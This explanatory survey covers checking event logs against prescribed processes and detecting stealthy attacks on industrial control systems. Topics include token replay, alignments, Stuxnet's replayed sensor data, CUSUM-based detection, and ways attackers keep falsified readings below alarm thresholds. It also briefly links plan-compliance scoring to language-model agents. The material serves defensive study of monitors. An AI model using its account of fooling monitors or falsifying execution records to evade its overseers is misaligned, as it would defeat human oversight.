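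The United States still has no final rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, though some operators already make such flights under waivers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, known as Part 108, in August 2025 and sent it for White House review on 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency missed the legal deadline of 7 December and that the rule was still under review the next day. A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate companies that provide services to drone operators.

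The proposal would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, whereas the pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft. Conformance monitoring cannot settle this dispute, because a drone can stay within its approved volume and still meet an aircraft that has filed no volume and broadcasts no position.

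## Comparing event logs with a prescribed process, 2005 to 2026

Skipped or added steps can't be measured in metres, as a drone's distance from its route can, so a monitor of discrete steps needs another way to measure how far a record is from the plan. Researchers in process mining, the study of software logs, have worked on this problem, mostly for office procedures such as insurance claims and loan applications.

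Conformance checking compares an event log against a process model. Each log entry names an activity and the case it belongs to, such as one claim or one tank filling. The sequence of activities in a case is its trace, so the trace of the tank record is O, P, D, S. A process model can permit many sequences, whereas the tank's plan lists only one.

The usual process model is a Petri net. *Conformance checking* (Dunzer and Matzner, 2019) reviewed 37 techniques, 28 of which used Petri nets. A Petri net consists of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which represent steps. A transition can fire only if each place leading into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to. The tank's plan is a row of four transitions (O, P, S and C), with a place at each end of the row and one between each pair of neighbouring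 transitions. A single token moves from the first place to the last. A net with several tokens can represent steps that run in parallel.

### Replaying a log with tokens

Rozinat and van der Aalst presented one of the first measures, token replay, in *Conformance Testing*, in 2005, and developed it in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*. A program fires the transitions in the order of the trace. If a transition lacks a token, the program adds the missing one and continues. At the end it counts the tokens produced (p), consumed (c), missing (m) and remaining (r), and calculates

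fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p).

A trace that the model permits has a fitness of 1. In the tank record, O, P and S fire normally, but C never fires, so a token remains in the place before C and one is missing from the last place. With p = c = 4 and m = r = 1, the fitness is 0.75.

The open drain has no effect on this score because Rozinat and van der Aalst removed all log entries that did not correspond to a step in the model. They did this because logs often contain status messages and other details that models omit. They recognised that removing entries could be a problem where people can insert extra activities into a case. It is a serious problem for a safety monitor, since an action that appears nowhere in the plan may be the most important entry in the log.

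The positions of the missing and remaining tokens can be more useful than the fitness score. Rozinat and van der Aalst's invented log of 1,459 insurance claims has a fitness of 0.995, but the tokens show that 51 claims skipped the consultation with an expert. Only the 252 high-value claims required this consultation, so about one in five of them skipped it.

Token replay is least reliable for traces that deviate badly, because every added token can make later deviations look normal. Suppose the tank controller starts the pump against a closed valve, opens the valve, starts the pump again, then stops the pump twice and closes the valve twice (P, O, P, S, S, C, C). The program adds one token for the first P. That token moves through the net alongside the original one, so the program accepts the repeated steps. The fitness is 0.88, higher than for a fill in which the controller's only error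 was not closing the valve.

In *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, Berti and van der Aalst (2020) call this token flooding and reduce it by identifying superfluous tokens. Their method is also much faster than the alternative described next. Token replay is still in use, for example in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), which applies it to encrypted logs.

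### Finding the cheapest matching

An alignment matches the whole trace to a complete run of the model. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, define three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the log and the model take the same step. In a log move, the log contains a step that the model does not take at that point. In a model move, the model takes a step that the log does not contain. The tank record has this alignment:

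| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | O | P | D | S | – |
| Model | O | P | – | S | C |
| Kind | Synchronous | Synchronous | Log | Synchronous | Model |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A cost function assigns a penalty to each move. In the standard one, the penalty is 1 for a log move or a model move and 0 for a synchronous move. It is also 0 for "silent" steps, which exist in the model but never produce a log entry. The total penalty here is 2.

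The other reading of the record, with D in place of S and S in place of C, now has a penalty of 4, because each replacement requires a log move and a model move. The alignment with the lowest total penalty is called optimal, but it may not describe what happened. The model move for C shows only that the log has no entry for closing the valve, either because the valve stayed open or because the entry was lost.

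To find the optimal alignment, a program treats the problem as a search for the cheapest path. Each position on the map combines a point in the trace with a state of the model, and each move leads to another position. With four log entries and four planned steps, the tank has 5 × 5 = 25 positions. A common search method, A*, always continues from the position with the lowest value of

cost so far + estimated remaining cost.

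If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path that A* selects is optimal. For the tank, a safe estimate is the number of remaining steps that occur on only one side. At the start the estimate is 2, because D and C each occur on only one side. Matching O keeps the total at 2, while treating O as a log move raises it to 4, so the search never returns to the log move. It reaches the end after visiting 6 of the 25 positions.

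Fitness then compares the optimal cost with the worst case, in which the log and the model never move together. Rehse, Pufahl and colleagues (2022), in *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics*, give the formula as

fitness = 1 − (optimal cost / worst-case cost).

The worst case for the tank is four log moves and four model moves, so the fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Token replay gives the same value by coincidence. If the drain had stayed shut, token replay would still give 0.75, but the alignment would give 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. For the flooded trace, the alignment has three surplus steps, so the fitness is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73.

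### Severity, values and times

A fitness of 0.75 does not distinguish between opening the drain and leaving the valve open, since each counts as one deviation. The wrong level, 0.86 m, does not lower the score, because S occurred in the right place. The score also depends on the job's length. One added step and one omitted step in a plan of 100 steps give a fitness of 0.99, however dangerous they are. Plan compliance scores for language-model agents have similar weaknesses when they weight all steps equally. Average fitness was nevertheless the most common summary figure in the 16 process mining tools that Rehse and colleagues examined.

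One remedy is to weight mismatches by severity. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some steps as milestones, with a very large penalty for omitting them. A HAZOP study could supply the weights, since it already ranks deviations by their consequences. In the next table, the weighted score adds 10 for opening the drain, 3 for failing to close the valve and 1 for any other mismatch.

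| Trace | Standard fitness | Weighted fitness |
|---|---|---|
| O, P, S (valve left open) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| O, P, D, S, C (drain opened) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| O, P, D, S (both) | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The standard score ranks the open drain as slightly less serious than the open valve only because the drain's trace is longer. The weights reverse the order, but they are judgements about this tank, and an alarm threshold that suits one set of weights will not suit another.

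Alignments can also include data. Zhang, Genga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets*, describe a cost function that adds 1 for each wrong value in a step that otherwise matches, and increases the penalty for an omitted step if it should have recorded a value. If S must record a level between 0.78 and 0.82 m, the cost of the tank record rises to 3 out of a possible 9, and its fitness falls to 0.67. The values checked can also include the time of a step, or the person or program that performed it. Zhang and colleagues warn against aligning the order of steps first and checking the data afterwards, because the first stage can produce an explanation that hides an important error in the data.

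Under this rule, levels of 0.83 m and 0.89 m count as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed graded penalties, which rise from 0 to 1 across a range of tolerable values. If the penalty starts at 0.82 m and reaches 1 at 0.90 m, where the tank has an opening, then the penalty is 0.13 at 0.83 m, 0.5 at 0.86 m and 0.88 at 0.89 m.

They tested the idea on 5,000 artificial traces of a loan process in which only applications for at least €10,000 should receive a fraud check. In 744 traces, a smaller loan received one, and the ordinary cost function did not distinguish between a mistaken check and a wrong amount. Graded penalties favoured the second explanation in 567 of these traces because the amount was close enough to the limit.

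The test did not show that these explanations were correct. Zhang and colleagues had no expert to set the tolerances, so they treated frequent values as acceptable. If a tank were regularly overfilled, the same method would classify overfilling as acceptable.

Dunzer and Matzner found that most techniques for checking event logs against a prescribed process compared only the order of steps, although logs often record times, costs and resources too.

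### Models that permit too much

A fitness of 1 means little if the model permits any sequence of steps. Process miners call such a model a "flower" because, when drawn, its steps surround one central place like petals. A flower model of the tank allows O, P, S, C and D in any order, any number of times. The tank record fits it perfectly, but so does a trace in which the controller only opens the drain.

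Precision measures this weakness. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) defines it as the share of the behaviour allowed by the model that the log contains. This share cannot be calculated by counting whole sequences if the model has a loop, because the model then permits infinitely many. A common alternative is to compare the next steps taken with the next steps allowed at each point the log reaches. Suppose every recorded fill is O, P, S, C. The plan allows one next step at each of the four points, and the log contains all four steps, so precision is 4/4 = 1. The flower model allows five next steps at each point, so its precision is 4/20 = 0.2.

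*Can process mining help in anomaly-based intrusion detection?* (2022) describes an unsuccessful attempt to detect network attacks using a model that a program learned from 20,000 cases of normal traffic. Fitness was 1 for other normal traffic and for all nine sets of attack traffic, so no threshold could separate them. In *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction*, Vitale and Pegoraro (2025) report that many detectors still rely on fitness alone. They instead extract several features from the comparison and pass them to a statistical detector.

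An attacker could also loosen the model deliberately. *Anti-Alignments* (Chatain, Boltenhagen and Carmona, 2019) describes a bank process that takes one payment and then transfers the money. A malicious change adds a loop that lets the process take several payments for one transfer. Runs with repeated payments then have a fitness of 1, and the usual precision measures hardly change. Chatain and colleagues search for an anti-alignment, the permitted run that differs most from everything in the log. Here it could be a run with five payments, which a person would recognise as wrong.

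Low precision is not always a fault. A plan for the tank may include an emergency procedure that nobody has needed yet, and removing it to raise the precision would make the tank more dangerous. Rozinat and van der Aalst leave it to someone who knows the process to decide whether low precision is a problem.

### Checking a job that is still running

Alignments are most useful for safety if a monitor can calculate them before the job ends. Schwanen and van der Aalst proved that finding an optimal alignment is PSPACE-complete for "safe" Petri nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve using memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Requiring that every run can finish properly does not make it easier. For process trees, which build a plan from nested sequences, choices, loops and parallel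 blocks, the problem is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems can take extremely long in the worst case.

Parallel steps are the main reason the comparison can take so long. A plan with 1,000 steps in a row and a log with 1,000 entries give about a million positions to search, which is manageable. A plan with ten parallel branches of ten steps each has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible states before the program considers the log. Calculation time grows only polynomially if there is a fixed limit on the number of tokens, which mark the current position in each branch. The same is true for process trees in which every activity has a unique name. Engineers can therefore make a plan easier to monitor by limiting parallel work or by giving each activity its own name in the log, such as separate names for the inlet and outlet valves.

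These are worst-case results, and many real alignments are quick to find. But the search is not guaranteed to finish in time for a monitor that must respond within a second. Such a monitor could use the lowest-cost complete matching found so far. Its cost is never below the optimal cost, so this shortcut can add false alarms but cannot make the monitor miss a trace whose optimal cost is above the threshold.

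Unfinished traces cause a separate problem. *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) points out that ordinary alignments assume a completed case, and recommends prefix-alignments for cases still in progress. A prefix-alignment matches the trace so far to the beginning of a permitted run and does not penalize the trace for missing steps that may still come.

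| Tank record so far | Cost of ordinary alignment | Cost of prefix-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| O | 3 | 0 |
| O, P | 2 | 0 |
| O, P, D | 3 | 1 |
| O, P, D, S | 2 | 1 |

The ordinary alignment penalises a fill that has barely begun. The prefix-alignment adds a penalty only when the drain opens, while there is still time to shut it. However, it never penalises the open valve, because C could always be the next entry. The monitor needs a deadline for C, or a signal that the job is over, before it can count C as missing.

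The explanation can also change as the trace grows. If the log reads O, S, either the controller left out P or it issued S too early. Each explanation involves one deviation. If C comes next, the first involves fewer deviations, and if P comes next, the second does. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm before it can identify which error occurred.

*Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) describes how to continue the previous search when a new entry arrives while still guaranteeing an optimal result. Simpler methods check only how pairs of activities relate, but are less useful for explaining deviations. A monitor switched on in the middle of a job records a trace with no beginning. *Conformance Checking for Trace Fragments Using Infix and Postfix Alignments* (Schuster, Föcking and colleagues, 2022) develops alignments for such traces,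 whether or not they also lack an end.

### Attacks in the logs of a model factory

Industrial controllers seem well suited to conformance checking because they repeat the same steps in a fixed order. *Process Discovery for Industrial Control System Cyber Attack Detection* (Myers, Radke and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a small-scale plant with a conveyor belt, a water tank and a pressure vessel, run by four standard Siemens controllers. During an eight-hour exercise, six attackers tried to disrupt the plant while four people defended it. In one attack, the attackers made the conveyor sort coloured pucks in the wrong direction. In another, they switched the water tank from automatic to manual control, which would have let them change the level at which its sensor responded.

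The controllers' logs recorded every value once a second. Myers and colleagues converted the logs into 1,855 events in 25 cases, each a complete run of the plant. Five cases contained attacks. The researchers used programs to learn process models from the first ten cases, which contained no attacks, and drew one more model by hand. They then aligned all 25 cases with each model.

| Process model | Cases flagged, out of 25 |
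|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 5 |
| Alpha algorithm | 5 |
| ILP Miner | 5 |
| Inductive Miner, keeping all observed behaviour | 5 |
| Inductive Miner, default settings | 24 |
| Flexible Heuristics Miner | 25 |

The first four models flagged exactly the five attacked cases. The last two flagged almost every case because their programs had discarded rare steps as noise, so normal but uncommon behaviour looked like a deviation. Discarding rare steps makes a diagram easier to read, but here it raised the false alarm rate to at least 95%.

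The perfect results come from small samples, so the true error rates could be well above zero. Five detections out of five are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Ten of the 20 harmless cases were also used to build the learned models, which leaves ten for an independent test, and no false alarms in ten cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. These figures also assume that future cases and attacks resemble those in the exercise.

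The check took place after the exercise, so it does not show how early a monitor could have warned the defenders. The calculation took less than 55 milliseconds for each model. Preparing the data was harder, because controllers do not usually record where one case ends and the next begins.

Myers, Suriadi and colleagues (2018) later reported in *Anomaly detection for industrial control systems using process mining* that conformance checking detected attacks missed by Snort, a widely used program for detecting network intrusions. Both methods, however, can detect only what appears in the data they monitor. The switch to manual control left an entry in the controller's log, but an attacker who changed only the stopping level could leave the order of steps intact, and one who falsified the log could make any process appear to conform.

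## Industrial control after Stuxnet, 2010 to 2026

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company, VirusBlokAda, found a new computer worm on machines in Iran. The worm, Stuxnet, targeted a plant at Natanz that enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. It changed how the centrifuges ran while the control room displayed what the operators expected to see. Earlier monitors had to cope with records that were incomplete or accidentally wrong, but Stuxnet's makers had falsified the record deliberately.

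### A false record of a healthy plant

According to Communications of the ACM, Stuxnet recorded pressures, temperatures and rotor speeds during normal operation and played them back on the plant's monitoring system during the attack. In one version, a 21-second recording played in a loop. The recorded data reached the automatic alarms as well as the operators' screens.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) described two attack routines, one that raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges and one that changed their speed. In the pressure attack, malicious code cut the controller's program off from the real signals. The program kept running on recorded values, so its commands were correct for the readings it received. A log of those commands would have conformed to the plant's design, although the commands no longer controlled the valves.

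Inspecting the controller would not have helped much either, because Stuxnet also hid its changes to the software. The display at Buncefield had at least stopped moving, whereas a replayed recording fluctuates like real data.

Normal behaviour was also a poor reference at Natanz, because the centrifuges broke so often that a few more failures would not have looked unusual. The monitoring screen showed a green dot for each running centrifuge and a grey dot for each one the protection system had isolated after a fault. Langner points out that grey dots appear even in official press photographs from 2008.

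How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Langner notes that no outsider knew how many controllers it had infected, and that the problems inspectors saw in 2009 could have had another cause. The case shows that attackers can falsify an execution record, but it does not give a miss rate for any monitor.

Sabotage software of this kind predates Stuxnet. The Hacker News (2026) reported on an analysis of fast16, which dates from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Fast16 could also spread by itself, with the aim of producing equivalent errors across a whole facility. Repeating a calculation on a second computer there could have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

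### Checking readings against physics

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) proposed looking for the effects of an attack instead of for malicious software. It argued that attackers may hide how they changed a program, but to do harm they must change the physical process, and their false readings or commands will not match its expected behaviour. A physics-based detector therefore predicts each sensor reading from the commands and past readings, then applies a chi-squared test or CUSUM to the differences between predicted and actual readings.

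Engineers already used these calculations to find faults, but an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can adjust false readings to avoid an alarm. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) distinguish attacks on the devices that carry out commands, on the sensors and on the controller. The table applies this distinction to the tank and adds the case in which all three are attacked at once.

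| What is false | Example | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of a command | The pump keeps running after a stop command | Sensor readings with the level predicted from the commands |
| A sensor reading | The level sensor reads 10 cm low | Sensor readings with the level predicted from the commands |
| The commands | The controller stops the pump at 0.95 m | Commands with those the approved program would give for the same readings |
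| Commands and all readings | The record shows a normal fill while the tank overflows | The record with a measurement from outside the system |

The commands need a separate check because, as with ordinary faults, the residual stays near zero when the machine correctly carries out a wrong command.

The last row shows a limit of the argument by Cárdenas and colleagues. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who control every sensor and device can keep the residuals near zero while the plant moves to an unsafe state. A monitor can use physics to detect a false record only if it receives at least one true measurement.

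### A simulated chemical reactor

Cárdenas and colleagues tested their approach on a computer model of a 122-cubic-metre reactor that turns gases into a liquid product. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa. Above 3,000 kPa it may suffer damage or explode, but running close to that limit is cheaper.

They began by asking which sensor most needed protection. They falsified the readings for pressure, production rate and the share of one ingredient in the waste gas, one at a time. Only false pressure readings drove the reactor above 3,000 kPa, and this took nearly 20 hours. Blocking a signal was much less harmful. In 20 runs with a 20-hour interruption, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. They concluded that an operator who could protect only one sensor should choose the pressure sensor.

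The detector used a linear model of the reactor and a separate CUSUM for each sensor. The standard CUSUM is best at finding a shift of known size, but attackers can choose any size and direction. The detector therefore subtracted an allowance from the absolute value of each residual and added up the results. The researchers set the allowance slightly above the average absolute residual in 10,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each. For pressure, the allowance was 4.1 kPa.

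Raising the threshold reduced false alarms exponentially but lengthened the detection delay only in proportion. With a pressure threshold of 5,000, the detector took an average of 1.8 hours to raise an alarm when false readings were 10% too low, and 0.3 hours when they were 50% too low. Because the reactor responds slowly, the researchers could safely double that threshold. In one run with the higher threshold, the pressure readings dropped to half their true value at hour 10 and the alarm came at hour 10.7. Without a response, the pressure would have reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2, so the alarm left more than 12 hours to act.

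There were no false alarms in 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each. If false alarms occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 18 months, at 95% confidence. But this figure applies to a simulation in which valves don't wear out and nobody recalibrates the sensors.

The researchers also tested an automatic response. After an alarm, the controller ignored the suspect sensor and used the model's estimate instead. This kept the reactor safe in every attack that the detector found. To see how false alarms would affect the reactor, they cut the thresholds to a tenth of their original values, which produced 220 false alarms across the tests on the three sensors. The pressure stayed below 2,800 kPa after these alarms, compared with a maximum of 2,757 kPa in runs without any.

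Such a response relies on the model instead of the sensor, and it can do so only for a limited time. If the tank's pump delivers 10% more than the model assumes, the estimate falls behind the actual level by 0.4 cm a minute, and a 20-minute fill based on estimates alone would end 8 cm too high. Cárdenas and colleagues recommended the response only as a temporary measure until a person investigates.

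Their last test assumed attackers who knew the model, the thresholds and the commands, and who kept every CUSUM below its threshold for 20 hours. The detection rate was zero, yet the pressure stayed below 3,000 kPa because the attackers could avoid an alarm only by making changes too small to cause an accident.

### Measuring the harm that stays hidden

Urbina and colleagues turned this observation into a metric for detectors. They reviewed earlier detectors and found no consistent way to compare them. Some papers only plotted residuals, and others gave detection rates for attacks that the researchers had chosen themselves.

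Their first results show why such rates are not very informative. They tested a room-sized water treatment plant that controls acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. At first, a linear model combined with CUSUM detected every attack they tried. They then assumed that the attackers knew the detector and adapted to it. Against a more detailed linear model, these attackers could still bring the water below pH 5, which is acidic enough to damage filters and pipes, in less than three minutes without triggering an alarm. Against the best nonlinear model, they needed more than five minutes.

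Against attackers who always stay below the threshold, the detection rate is zero by definition, whatever the detector. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot two other quantities:

- the greatest harm per unit of time that can occur without an alarm
- the average time between false alarms

If two detectors have the same time between false alarms, the better one permits less undetected harm. The comparison uses time between false alarms rather than a false alarm rate because a rate depends on how often the test makes a decision. An operator can judge whether one false alarm an hour is tolerable, but a rate of 0.1% could mean one a week or one every few minutes.

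The tank example shows why a test with memory does well on this measure. Suppose the controller fills the tank ten times a day and a trustworthy flow meter gives an independent estimate of each final level. In a sound tank, the residual between the level sensor and this estimate has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the sensor reads c centimetres low, the tank ends up c centimetres too full.

A test on single readings raises no alarm as long as the residual stays within its limit, however many times this happens. With a limit of 3 cm, an error of almost 3 cm can last indefinitely. A CUSUM instead grows by c − b at every fill, where b is the allowance. For n fills to pass without an alarm, the total must not exceed the threshold h:

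n(c − b) ≤ h, so c ≤ b + h/n.

As n increases, h/n approaches zero, so the largest error that can last approaches b. The next table combines this bound with the false alarm intervals from the earlier discussion of control charts.

| Test | Fills between false alarms | Largest hidden error over 10 fills | Largest hidden error that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, limit 0.5 cm | 3 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
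| Single reading, limit 2 cm | 44 | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| Single reading, limit 3 cm | 741 | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| CUSUM, b = 0.5 cm, h = 4 cm | 335 | 0.9 cm | 0.5 cm |
| CUSUM, b = 0.5 cm, h = 5 cm | 931 | 1.0 cm | 0.5 cm |
| CUSUM, b = 0.5 cm, h = 6 cm | 2,553 | 1.1 cm | 0.5 cm |

The single-reading test could limit a lasting error to 0.5 cm only by raising a false alarm every three fills, whereas the CUSUM does so with one false alarm in about three months. Raising the CUSUM's threshold from 4 to 6 cm makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer and adds only 0.2 cm to the error that could persist over ten fills.

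The CUSUM test is worse at catching brief errors. With a threshold of 5 cm, it allows an error of 5.5 cm in one fill, while the single-reading test allows 3 cm. Engineers can run both tests if they accept somewhat more false alarms.

These figures are worst cases for planning safety margins, and they depend on how the model predicts the level. If the monitor has no flow meter and predicts each minute's level by adding the expected rise to the last reading, hidden errors can accumulate. An error of 0.5 cm in each minute's predicted rise adds up to 10 cm over a 20-minute fill, which is one reason to measure harm per unit of time.

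Urbina and colleagues used a real water tank to compare tests that check one reading at a time with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up errors over time. The tank's controller closed the inlet when the sensor read 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so an attacker had to hide an error of 0.3 m to cause an overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading tests, a lot of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With the CUSUM, no water spilled at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

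The average of 170 minutes between false alarms comes from eight hours of normal operation, which included only about three of them. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55 minutes to 13 hours. Even at 170 minutes, one tank would produce more than eight false alarms a day.

Murguia and Ruths made the same comparison mathematically. They worked out how to tune the chi-squared test and the CUSUM to the same false alarm rate, then calculated an upper bound on how far an undetected attack could disturb the system under each.

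The harm an attack causes also depends on the controller. In a simulation of a power grid, Urbina and colleagues falsified the commands to a generator but left the frequency readings intact. A controller that responded only to the current error left the frequency permanently off its 60 Hz target, while one that also added up past errors eventually brought it back. The temporary deviation could still be dangerous, because a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. When the readings were false, the second controller gave no lasting advantage.

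### Detectors that learn from recorded data

Physical models take expert work to build, and many plants don't have one. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that water networks often have few sensors and no accurate, calibrated model. Many researchers have therefore trained detectors on recorded data. Two common sources are SWaT, a water treatment testbed, and WADI, a water distribution testbed.

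These datasets usually have a training recording of normal operation and a test recording in which attacks interrupt normal operation. Some learned detectors predict the next readings and calculate residuals, as detectors based on physical models do. Others measure how far recent readings are from a learned pattern.

In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) classify detectors by which of three things they check: whether sensors agree with each other, whether each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones, and whether the readings have their usual average and noise. PASAD, for example, learns each sensor's typical pattern separately and raises an alarm when recent readings move too far from it. Its developers tested it on SWaT, on a simulated reactor and on data from a Swedish water distribution plant.

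A detector can do well on a test recording without having learned how the plant works. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors against falsified records and found that three had not reliably learned the plant's physical properties. A contest to detect simulated attacks on a water network provides similar evidence. Albustami and Taha report that the only one of its seven entries with a physical model did best, although the attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

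Scoring rules can make weak detectors look strong. The simplest measure, accuracy, is the share of readings a detector classifies correctly. If attacks take up 12% of a test recording, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 88%. Erba and Tippenhauer recommend looking at the share of attack readings the detector flags, which would be zero here.

Many researchers use the F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are real:

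F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is 1 minus the miss rate. But they often apply a rule known as point adjustment before calculating it. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. The reasoning is that an operator needs only one alarm per attack. However, the rule treats false alarms differently, because it still counts them one reading at a time.

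The effect can be very large. For example, a recording might contain 100,000 readings, taken one per second, with 20 attacks of 600 readings each. A useless detector might flag 1% of the readings at random.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 99% | 0.2% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 12% | 93% |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.96 |

During a 600-reading attack, random flags will almost certainly hit at least one reading, and the rule then counts all 600 as detected, even though the detector has not improved. Measuring the time between false alarms reveals the problem immediately, because this detector raises one every 100 seconds.

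In simulations published in 2025, Albustami and Taha showed that false readings could also evade two established tests, the chi-squared test and CUSUM. On two standard water networks, these readings could raise operating costs and alter flows for long periods without triggering an alarm. In *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids*, Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb (2025) found that a more complete model, covering both the generators and the flow of power through the network, leaves much less room for undetected falsification.

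### Independent sensors and test signals

The most direct remedy is a measurement that the attackers cannot change. Erba and Tippenhauer compare the attack to a security camera that shows an old recording. Someone who can see the weather may notice that the daylight in the picture is wrong. In the tank, a flow meter could provide a similar check, but only if its signal reaches the monitor by a separate route. A second level sensor connected to the same compromised controller would give no protection. An independent device also needs regular testing, as the broken switch at Buncefield shows.

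Adding sensors to an existing plant can be difficult and expensive, according to *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021). A cheaper option is to use the noise of the sensors already there. An abstract in the CPS-VO archive describes a detector that identified sensors on SWaT and WADI by their noise, with an accuracy above 90%. It also detected attacks on SWaT designed to avoid statistical alarms. The accuracy figure is for identifying sensors, not detecting attacks. If a monitor checked one sensor every minute and treated each wrong identification as an alarm, a 10% error rate would mean 144 false alarms a day.

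Chamanbaz and colleagues describe another approach, related to active fault diagnosis, which adds unpredictable test signals to the commands and checks whether the sensors respond as expected. A replayed recording of earlier sensor readings will not contain the response to the current signal.

The tank controller could, for example, pause the pump for one minute at a random time during each fill. The real level would stay constant during the pause, while an old recording would show a rise of 4 cm. The error in each level reading has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 1.4 cm. If the monitor raises an alarm when the apparent rise exceeds 2 cm, one pause gives false alarm and miss rates of about 8% each. Averaging over four pauses reduces both to about 0.2%.

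Four pauses extend a 20-minute fill to 24 minutes. Azzam and colleagues warn that the reduced control performance may be unacceptable in a safety-critical plant. The test fails if attackers can observe the signal and imitate the response.

### Warnings based on closeness to danger

Azzam and colleagues propose warning operators before there is any sign of an attack. They simulated an attack that gradually made a reactor's level sensor read too low. A chi-squared test raised no alarm, and the reactor overflowed 34 hours after the falsification began.

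The system estimates whether an undetected attack could take the plant from its present state to an unsafe one, and how far away that unsafe state is. It does not try to determine whether the readings are false. Because the displayed level may be wrong, the system calculates a range that probably contains the true level, then predicts how this range could change. When the risk passes a threshold, operators can collect more data or take safety measures.

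Suppose the tank has an opening at 0.90 m and the CUSUM can miss an error of up to 5.5 cm in one fill. When the display shows 0.80 m, the true level could be 0.855 m. With the pump adding 4 cm a minute, the liquid could reach the opening in just over a minute. A rule that warns operators two minutes before a possible overflow would trigger at a displayed level of 0.765 m, which every normal fill reaches.

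Lowering the planned level to 0.76 m would stop these warnings but reduce each fill by 5%. Adding the single-reading test would limit the hidden error to 3 cm, so the plan could allow 0.78 m. A better detector can thus restore some of the capacity lost by planning cautiously. Such warnings would be a bigger problem for a plant that must operate close to its limits, like the reactor that is cheapest to run near 3,000 kPa.

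Azzam and colleagues compare a warning to a failed login, which may justify a closer look but does not prove an intrusion. The system also takes considerable human effort to set up.

### False alarms at a working plant

Urbina and colleagues recorded over 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers. About 91.5% of the signals never changed, 5.3% switched between a few values, and 3.2% varied continuously. The researchers modelled the continuous signals from their past values.

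The CUSUM again allowed less hidden change than a single-reading test with the same time between false alarms, so the ranking of the tests did not depend on the small testbed or the simulation. Using a second, closely related signal to improve the predictions reduced the hidden change further, provided that an attacker could falsify only one of the two signals.

The published comparisons cover only settings with at most about 1,000 seconds between false alarms. Even at 1,000 seconds, one signal would produce about 86 false alarms a day, and 100 signals would together produce one every ten seconds. The comparisons show which test is better, but not that control room operators could tolerate either.

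Urbina and colleagues considered operating plants the best source of data on false alarms, because testbeds and simulations are less representative. They could not attack a plant that supplies drinking water, so they calculated the hidden change from its recordings. Testbeds permit some real attacks, but not ones that would destroy the equipment. The researchers made one of the testbed's pumps ignore commands to stop, and the CUSUM detected the attack. They studied undetected versions of this attack only in simulation, because the rapid switching involved would have damaged real pumps.

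## Drones and robots with learned controllers, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can falsify a drone's sensor readings without changing its software. Sound at the resonant frequency of the drone's gyroscope causes false rotation readings, and a radio transmitter can imitate the satellite signals the drone uses to determine its position. Physics-based detectors like those for industrial plants can reveal such attacks, but they have much less time because a drone can crash within seconds, while the simulated reactor took hours to become dangerous.

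### Learning how a vehicle responds

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, fitted a linear model to recordings of each vehicle's own missions:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + Du(k)

As before, x is the state and y the predicted reading, but the input u is now the target that the navigation software gives the controller, such as a roll angle (sideways tilt) of 10°. Choi and colleagues call these equations control invariants. They model both the vehicle and its controller, so the monitor can detect a change to the controller's settings. But a wrong target from the navigation software causes no alarm, as with wrong commands in the tank.

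All quadcopters share the same form of equations, so software only has to find the coefficients. Data from about five missions were enough to find them for one quadcopter.

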